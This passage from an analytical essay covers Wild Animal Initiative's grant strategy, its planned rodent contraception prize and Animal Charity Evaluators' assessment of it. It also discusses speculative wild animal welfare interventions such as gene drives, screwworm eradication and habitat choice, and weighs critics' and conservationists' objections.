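That variety was deliberate. In the first phase of its strategy, from about 2019 to 2023, Wild Animal Initiative wanted scientists to take the subject seriously. It asked ecologists to interpret their data in terms of welfare, and animal welfare scientists to adapt their methods to the wild. Animal Ethics' studies had already found that scientists and students were interested in several topics. Grant applications were stronger evidence of interest, because scientists had to write a proposal rather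 than just say they were interested. Hundreds did, though it is difficult to know how many would have been interested without the money.

In the second phase, from about 2023 to 2026, the organisation put more emphasis on what distinguishes the field from related ones, and directed grants to research on the most numerous animals and the worst causes of suffering. A large share went to research on rodents. A significant amount also went to research on invertebrates, almost all of it on measuring their welfare, since nobody can do much to help them until those measurements improve.

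Other scientists seem to be taking an interest in the research. About a third of the 2025 meeting of Britain's Animal Welfare Research Network dealt with wild animals, and the journal *Integrative & Comparative Biology* invited Wild Animal Initiative's researchers to put together a special issue. Several grantees are setting up what would be the first academic centre for the ecological side of the subject, partly funded by their university. But the field still depends on Wild Animal Initiative for nearly all its funding, which is precarious now that the organisation has lost its own largest funder.

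The third phase, which began in 2026, responds to a weakness that the organisation admits. Too few projects have built on earlier ones. It has therefore replaced its old grants, which differed mainly in size, with four types that follow one another:

- Seed grants pay for observation and pilot studies of species whose lives and problems scientists understand poorly.
- Validation grants pay for tests of welfare indicators in species whose basic biology is already familiar.
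- Welfare ecology grants pay experienced teams to use validated indicators to study how welfare relates to things like food supply or population density.
- Intervention grants, which will start in 2027, pay for developing and testing ways to help.

A team studying voles, for example, might first record how they behave in a hard winter. It could then check whether some change in behaviour reliably accompanies hunger, and use that change to compare voles in crowded and uncrowded fields. The organisation would expect to pay for a trial of an intervention such as contraception only after several such comparisons. Teams can skip early steps that others have already completed.

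The rules also press scientists to publish. Anyone who has had a grant before must show that the project led to a paper focused on welfare within a year of its end, though a preprint is enough. This should help new applicants, who can't build on unpublished results.

### A prize for rodent contraception

The organisation's most concrete plan for an intervention is a research competition for rodent birth control that could replace poison. Several contraceptives work on rodents in the laboratory, but Wild Animal Initiative reports that pilot projects have repeatedly failed to show that the available products work in the field.

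Controlling rats' fertility is harder in the field because wild rats, unlike caged ones, may prefer the rubbish behind a restaurant to what they are given. Even if every rat in an alley becomes infertile, others can move in from the next street. The pilots have not produced enough data to show how people should use the products on a large scale, or how the products affect the rats' welfare. The organisation does not conclude that the products can't work, but it thinks independent researchers need to find out which are best and how to apply them.

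The plan has two stages. Scientists and donors would first meet to decide what a winning product must do, at a cost of $169,000 to $240,000. The higher figure would pay for holding the meeting on a remote island where invasive rodents threaten rare birds. Conservation X Labs, the partner that would run the competition, has found that such settings help persuade rich donors to attend. The competition would cost another $1 million to $3 million. Teams would submit designs, semi-finalists would receive money to build prototypes, and the best solution would win the main prize.

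A prize suits this problem better than most others in the field because the organisers can describe success in advance, and pesticide companies, cities and conservationists all have their own reasons to pay for it. Wild Animal Initiative hopes they will supply most of the prize money. But a contestant could win by reducing rat numbers without showing that the rats are better off, unless the rules also require evidence about welfare.

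### How Animal Charity Evaluators judges it

Animal Charity Evaluators was an early supporter of Wild Animal Initiative. It gave the group grants in November 2019 and July 2020, totalling $90,000 according to its *Recommended Charities* page, and made it a Top Charity in November 2020. It had previously reserved that rating for groups that worked mainly on farmed animals. In *Our Thinking on our Recommendation of Wild Animal Initiative*, the evaluators conceded that they couldn't yet judge well how tractable the problem was. They considered an academic field an ambitious but promising way to help in the long term. Wild Animal Initiative (2021) said that the decision "largely amounted to a bet on our theory of change", meaning its account of how the work should eventually help animals.

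The evaluators have recommended the organisation ever since, most recently on 4 November 2025 in *Announcing our 2025 Charity Recommendations*. Each recommendation lasts two years, so the organisation was not among the charities due for re-evaluation that Mak (2026) listed in *Announcing the Charities Under Evaluation in 2026*. Its next full review should come in 2027.

For the 2025 review, the evaluators tried to work out what donors get for their money. They estimated that each $1 million spent across the organisation's programmes produces, all together:

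| Programme | Results per $1 million of total spending |
|---|---|
| Grants | 5 completed projects, 4 peer-reviewed papers, 1 validated welfare metric |
| In-house research | 2 completed projects, 2 peer-reviewed papers |
| Outreach | 50 new members of the research community, 28 people trained, about a third of a new university course or module |

Some of these figures rest on Wild Animal Initiative's own estimates. More importantly, publishing a paper does not by itself help animals. The evaluators normally compare charities in suffering-adjusted days (SADs), each roughly one day of intense pain for one animal, but they could not reliably estimate how many SADs Wild Animal Initiative prevents per dollar.

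The evaluators did build a speculative model of how papers and new researchers might speed up the field and eventually reduce suffering. An example with invented numbers shows why this is difficult. Suppose a future intervention would prevent a billion SADs a year, and spending $1 million on research now has a 1% chance of making it arrive a year sooner. The expected benefit is 10 million SADs, or 10 per dollar. If the chance is 0.01%, the benefit falls to 0.1 per dollar. Nobody has data that could show which probability is closer to the truth. The evaluators ran their model many times with different assumptions, and even under cautious ones the organisation looked plausibly competitive with their other recommended charities, but they sensibly gave the result little weight.

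Their recommendation therefore depends mostly on the reasoning behind the strategy, which they find very convincing, though with moderate-to-high uncertainty. They are more convinced that grants will make the field credible than that the funded studies will lead directly to interventions. One organisation can't fill such large gaps in knowledge, so its best hope is to persuade universities to do most of the research and mainstream funders to pay for it. New York University has already obtained some mainstream money for a project by emphasising the project's benefits for the environment and human health, and it credited Wild Animal Initiative with making that possible.

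The evidence is weaker for the later steps between producing research and helping animals. The review found no sign that researchers widely use the new metrics. It found only anecdotes about independent collaborations, partly because the organisation doesn't systematically track collaborations it isn't involved in. Even excellent research would help animals only if governments, wildlife managers or advocates acted on it, and the evaluators expect this to happen most readily where a measure also benefits people. The evaluators also had few good studies of whether deliberately building an academic field works, so they relied on experts, case studies and theory.

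The next review could be harder to pass. Mak says Animal Charity Evaluators now wants more measurable changes in outcomes from charities that work in unpredictable environments, which is partly why it chose not to re-evaluate a Chinese food charity in 2026. It is unclear whether it will apply a similar standard to a charity with such a long timescale.

### Seven years and no animals helped?

Some donors have lost patience. In a 2026 online discussion, one critic complained that after seven years and many millions of dollars in spending, Wild Animal Initiative could not point to a single animal whose welfare had improved. The critic accepted that building a field takes time but expected at least some interventions to be ready by now.

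Wild Animal Initiative had already answered a similar complaint in *Why hasn't WAI implemented interventions yet?* Its short answer was "Because that's not what we've been trying to do." The organisation agreed that it would not deserve its recommendation if it had spent six years looking for measures to implement as soon as possible and had achieved only what it has so far. Someone who helped launch it recalled expecting to wait 50 years or more for an exciting large-scale intervention. At the organisation's current budget of about $4 million a year, 50 years of work would cost roughly what donors gave to farmed animal welfare in 2020.

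This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the organisation has not helped animals directly. It is less effective against the complaint that nobody has said when the field will be finished, or what result would persuade donors to stop. The slow publication and the shortage of projects that build on one another are more worrying than the lack of interventions, because they are failures even by the standards of field-building.

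A former employee of Wild Animal Initiative, who now works on interventions, defended it by comparing it with cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. Donors who care about animals have also spent heavily on cultivated meat, before it could replace much farming. The critic replied that a crude cultivated burger existed before those donors got involved, so they could see what they were paying to improve. Wild Animal Initiative is still trying to find out which problems matter most and what might solve them.

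The former employee also argued that the alternatives are less certain than they look. Someone who considers how changes in land use affect wild animals can't be confident that farmed animal campaigns do good overall, and has a strong reason to pay for research. This argument weakens the case for the alternatives, but it isn't evidence that this particular research will succeed. It also won't persuade donors who give little weight to effects that nobody can predict.

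The most useful part of the reply was its estimated timelines. The former employee hoped to have a cost-effective rodent contraceptive in large-scale use within five to eight years. Three to five years of research might be enough to judge whether preventing birds from hitting windows does more good than harm, which is uncertain because the surviving birds would keep eating insects and competing for food. Wildlife vaccination might not work out, but if it did, a recommendation should be ready within ten years. The former employee said none of this would be possible without the ideas and trained scientists that Wild Animal Initiative had helped to produce.

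These estimates are specific enough for donors to check, starting with the window research between about 2029 and 2031. But they come from someone committed to the work, and earlier hopes have proved optimistic. Wild Animal Initiative (2021) called pigeon contraception "almost shovel-ready" in a planning document, but its first intervention grants won't open until 2027.

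## What would they accept once technology allows more?

Neither organisation has published a list of far-reaching measures it would accept. Wild Animal Initiative's goal is much more modest than redesigning nature. It wants its field to become as established as conservation biology is today, with a large literature, secure academic funding and governments that count wild animal welfare among their aims. Individual staff members have gone further and discussed spreading genes through wild populations, designing new landscapes and, in one extreme hypothetical case, preventing wild animals from coming into existence.

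### Changes that last until people undo them

In December 2019 Wild Animal Initiative published *Persistence and reversibility* (Eckerström Liedholm, 2019), a report on how long the effects of an intervention should last. Eckerström Liedholm writes in the first person, so the conclusions are closer to one researcher's opinion than to official policy.

Persistence is how long the difference an action makes is expected to last. If people plant a forest in a field where one would have grown anyway 25 years later, they can take credit for only 25 years of forest. Refilling a bird feeder has very low persistence, even if someone does it every month for decades, because each refill soon runs out.

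Reversibility is the share of an intervention's effects that would be worth undoing if it went wrong. It is the value of r that makes this sum as large as possible:

r × V − C(r) × E

Here r is the share undone, V is the benefit of undoing everything, C(r) is the cost of undoing that share, and E is the good that each unit of money could do elsewhere. Eckerström Liedholm gives the example of a dam that turns out to be a mistake. Removing it drains 95% of the flooded land, but draining the last ponds would require canals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that draining all the land is worth 100 units, removing the dam costs $1,000, digging the canals costs another $20,000, and every $1,000 could do 1 unit of good elsewhere. Removing the dam alone gains 95 − 1 = 94 units. Digging the canals as well gains 100 − 21 = 79, so it is better to stop at 95%.

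An ideal intervention would last without upkeep and still be easy to undo, but these qualities usually conflict. A change that survives weather, evolution and competition from other species will often survive people's attempts to remove it too. A contraceptive, by contrast, is easy to withdraw but stops working when people stop supplying it.

Eckerström Liedholm leans towards reversible measures because the public is more likely to accept them, and because future people will probably know more and may have better values. But future people might care less about animals, and could then easily undo reversible gains. Humans might also die out, and measures that need people to maintain them, such as bird feeders, would then stop helping animals. The report cites an estimate that the chance of human extinction within a century is as high as 19%, and argues that even 2% would be enough to take into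 account.

### How a gene drive spreads and fades

Gene drives might combine the two qualities. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. In *Editing Nature*, the philosopher Kyle Johannsen (2020) explains how a drive built with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, raises that share to nearly all. The edited gene sits on one of a pair of chromosomes and cuts the other at the matching place. The cell repairs the cut by copying the edited gene across, so both chromosomes carry it.

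If the copying always works, an animal lacks the gene only if both its parents lacked it. With random mating, and if the gene does its carriers no harm, the share of animals without it is squared each generation. Suppose 1% of a population carries the gene at first. The share without it falls from 0.99 to 0.99², or about 0.98, and then to about 0.96. After six generations about 47% of the animals carry the gene, and after nine more than 99% do. Nine generations take less than a year for an insect that breeds every month, but 27 years for a mammal that breeds every three years.

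Even if the gene makes its carriers somewhat less likely to survive and breed, natural selection could take hundreds of generations to remove it. Biologists might do it much faster by releasing a second drive that overwrites the first. Eckerström Liedholm points out that genes have evolved ways to preserve information against natural decay, but not against deliberate editing by people.

Another option is a daisy-chain drive, which is designed to disappear over time. In a version with three elements, C helps B to spread, and B helps A, which carries the useful trait. Nothing helps C, so animals inherit it in the ordinary way, and natural selection gradually removes it if it reduces survival or reproduction. B then loses its advantage and disappears, followed by A. This could let scientists run a limited field trial, or let one country use a drive without imposing it on its neighbours. It depends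 on the right design, because an element that has already reached every animal will not disappear in this way, as there is no alternative left for selection to favour.

In 2019 none of the reversal methods was ready for field use, and Eckerström Liedholm wrote that releasing a gene drive immediately would probably be "highly negligent". The report recommends extensive laboratory tests, followed by trials on isolated populations of species that are not under threat. A drive that reduces fertility too far could wipe out a species, which a second drive could not reverse.

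In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Meyer Shorb was enthusiastic about gene drives, which he thought might one day make wild animals immune to diseases. But he worried that the public would come to distrust them as it had genetically modified food, a distrust he blamed on the conduct of Monsanto and other companies. He wanted to move as slowly as possible, starting with something that clearly helps people, such as eradicating malaria, and only later using drives designed mainly for wild animals.

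### What happened to the screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, and its larvae eat the living flesh. Meyer Shorb called its eradication a good candidate for a highly cost-effective, large-scale intervention. People have already eradicated it across most of a continent without gene drives, by sterilising male flies with radiation and releasing them in huge numbers. Females that mated with them produced no viable offspring, so the population shrank. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, the United States was free of the fly by 1966. It then worked with other countries to push the fly south through Mexico and Central America.

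They did this to protect livestock. Meyer Shorb knew of no study of the effects on wild animals, though he suspected that far more of them than livestock had suffered from the fly. Wild Animal Initiative was considering a project to find out which species the fly affects and model how much its eradication had helped them.

He also said that the fly was functionally eradicated everywhere north of Panama, but this claim was already out of date. Panama and Costa Rica had identified a new outbreak in 2023, and by June 2026 the fly had reappeared in the United States. Officials had confirmed 128 cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by 12 November (Kite, 2026, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*). The fly was still spreading at the end of that month, and a shortage of sterile flies was holding back the response (Davies, 2026, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*).

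The official count is a poor measure of cases in wild animals because ranchers inspect their cattle, but nobody inspects most deer. The first case that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) confirmed in American wildlife, in October, was an elk that a hunter had killed on a game ranch and reported.

The fly's return shows why persistence matters, since eradicating a species from one region lasts only as long as people can keep it out. Johannsen notes that releasing sterile males doesn't work everywhere, and he agrees with the biologist Kevin Esvelt that people should use CRISPR to wipe the fly out for good. That would last much longer, but Eckerström Liedholm advises against this kind of extinction because nobody can reverse it. Keeping a captive colony would be a sensible precaution. The benefit of extinction might not be permanent, since another parasite could eventually take the fly's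 place.

### Choosing which animals will live

Meyer Shorb's favourite example of a large-scale intervention is choosing which trees to plant, which needs no new technology. A United Nations programme already pays farmers to plant forests that store carbon, and it has added conservation and local incomes to its goals. He imagines adding wild animal welfare too. In many places people could plant either pines or broad-leaved trees, and the two kinds of forest support different animals in different numbers. If researchers could estimate, even roughly, how well those animals live, planners could choose the better forest. Since both kinds already exist elsewhere, ecologists would have some idea of what to expect.

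The choice depends heavily on whether the animals' lives are good overall. Suppose a pine forest would support 1,000 voles and an oak forest 3,000, all else being equal. The oak forest is better by 2,000 units if the average vole's life is worth +1, and worse by 2,000 if it is worth −1. Meyer Shorb would start with easier comparisons, such as two forests with similar insects and birds but different numbers of mammals. When interviewer Luisa Rodriguez asked which ecosystems contain the most happiness or suffering, he said he didn't know.

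He also speculated about new landscapes. Climate change and invasive species are already creating new ecosystems by accident, so people might eventually design some on purpose. If most forest animals have good lives, adding far more nuts and berries might make a forest more like an orchard for them. If many kinds of animals have bad lives, quieter places such as alpine meadows or deserts might be better. His strangest suggestion was a desert where bison roam between pools containing coral reefs, though he admitted that this was suspiciously close to what he enjoys looking at himself.

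### Could animals live without pain?

Rodriguez also asked about removing the biological basis of suffering. Meyer Shorb was doubtful because pain protects animals. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and many of them die young even though they can understand danger and have other people to warn them. A mouse that felt no pain would probably do worse. He could imagine designing an artificial intelligence that registered harm as a colour instead of pain, but pain is a large part of why existing animals avoid harm.

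The least implausible version he could think of would switch pain off only when it no longer helps. Owls swallow mice whole, so a gene might block a mouse's pain once the chemicals in an owl's stomach touched its skin. The mouse would be unable to survive by then, and might avoid a few minutes of agony.

Johannsen distinguishes the sensation of pain from how much an animal minds it, and reports that researchers have engineered mice that still feel pain but are less disturbed by it. In principle, such animals could still notice and avoid harm, but he thinks they would learn less well from bad experiences and might lose some of their capacity for pleasure. Limiting the change to the first few weeks of life, when most of the young die, could avoid these problems. It would also target the deaths that matter most to the argument about net-negative lives. But it could be self-defeating, since a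 young animal that learns badly from pain may be more likely to die. Johannsen would prefer to change behaviour, for example by making fast-breeding species have fewer young and care for them more.

### If nothing else worked

In the hardest question of the interview, Rodriguez asked Meyer Shorb to suppose that, several decades from now, scientists were confident that wild animals suffer enormously, and that no intervention they had tested could reliably deal with it all. Would he then support getting rid of wild places, for instance by paving over the Amazon?

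He answered that, within his own value system, "yes, that is a choice I would want to make." He does not value beauty, naturalness or diversity enough to let vast suffering continue for their sake, and he called the opposite view "pretty cruel". He compared the choice to campaigning for an end to factory farming, which would mean fewer animals born into terrible lives. People also have their pets put down when they expect only more suffering, and some make a similar choice for themselves.

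These comparisons work only if the animals' lives are bad overall. Rodriguez had stipulated enormous suffering, which could exist alongside even greater happiness, but Meyer Shorb seems to have assumed that the suffering outweighed the happiness. Paving over the Amazon would also prevent any good lives there, whereas someone who has a dying dog put down is deciding about one animal whose condition they know. Meyer Shorb's answer is reasonable given his values and assumptions, but it doesn't support clearing habitat now. He said that nobody was close to needing to consider anything so extreme, and that choosing between forests was a much milder version of the same decision.

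Before he answered, he had given two reasons for not dwelling on such ideas. The first comes from *Consequentialism and Nonhuman Animals*, in which John and Sebo (2020) oppose what they call the "logic of the logger", the argument that if most wild animals have net-negative lives, destroying their habitats would make the world better. They oppose it even though they accept classical utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. They distinguish what makes an act right from how people should decide what to do. People who try to calculate the consequences of everything they do will make mistakes and find excuses, so they may do more good by respecting animals' lives and building caring relationships with them.

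John and Sebo predict that people who take part in destroying animals and their homes will come to see animals as expendable. They base this partly on research into meat-eating, which suggests that people ease their discomfort by deciding that the animals they eat have less of a mind. A society that cleared forests out of compassion might therefore become less compassionate and treat all its other animals worse. Tomasik, who has argued for encouraging habitat loss, thinks the risk of being misunderstood shouldn't stop advocates from doing the right thing. John and Sebo reply that the destruction would change people's attitudes whatever their motives.

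This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Meat-eaters have a selfish reason to think less of animals that someone trying to spare animals pain would not have. John and Sebo say they are less sure about this argument than about their similar argument against farming animals.

Meyer Shorb's second reason is practical. Finding out whether such a drastic measure was justified would require help from conservation biologists, ecologists and experts on animal behaviour, most of whom are deeply committed to protecting wild animals and their habitats. He thinks that raising the idea would put them off, so advocates should be very reluctant to emphasise it. He added that he was not "proposing a Trojan horse" and that the subject was simply not an interesting one for the next few years or decades.

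### Should conservationists be worried?

Conservationists have some reason to be suspicious. Sandler and Palmer describe a movement whose supporters ultimately want to manage ecosystems for the welfare of individual animals, which would conflict with letting ecological and evolutionary processes take their course. They quote the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's hope for "the gradual supplanting of the natural by the just", and mention proposals to engineer predators to stop hunting. Critics call such plans arrogant and paternalistic, and say a small group of people is claiming to know what is best for every other species. They also doubt that anyone could make these changes gradually. An ecosystem without predation, hunger or competition might not function as an ecosystem, and would be more like an enormous zoo.

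Meyer Shorb responds to some of these objections. He agrees that people shouldn't guess what is best for animals, and says the research is meant to find out what animals would ask for. He also disputes the idea of untouched nature. The woods that European settlers found in Massachusetts were open because Native Americans had been burning the undergrowth for generations. He adds that few people would let children die of malaria because it is natural.

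He would also like something much more modest than a redesigned planet, which is for more decisions to include someone who represents the animals. This happened on a strip of land in Toronto, where nesting cormorants were killing the trees and the original plan was to kill the birds. After activists objected, a group that included someone to represent the cormorants found another solution. People moved nests while the birds were away for the winter and encouraged them to settle on one side of the site.

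Sandler and Palmer don't name Wild Animal Initiative or Animal Ethics in their discussion, and the boldest proposals they describe come from philosophers, not from either organisation's programme. They also raise a problem that applies directly to Meyer Shorb. The collapse in wild vertebrate numbers over the past 50 years begins to look like a good thing if wild lives are bad, nobody can improve them, and welfare comes before other values. Critics treat this as a reason to reject the whole view. Meyer Shorb accepts a similar conclusion in principle but doesn't think anyone has established the first two conditions.

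His denial of a Trojan horse is still mostly fair. He answered the question in public, and the research could just as easily show that many wild animals have good lives, which would strengthen the case for protecting their habitats. But he keeps quiet about extreme measures partly because the scientists he needs would object to them. Keeping quiet for that reason risks damaging trust, just as Animal Ethics' advice on messages does.

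That advice, to avoid subjects such as engineering ecosystems until awareness grows, is closer to what conservationists fear than anything Meyer Shorb said. Animal Ethics also puts great weight on the future, because if wild animals exist for even another 10,000 years, nearly all the animals that people could ever help have not yet been born. Changing attitudes now could therefore matter more than any rescue.
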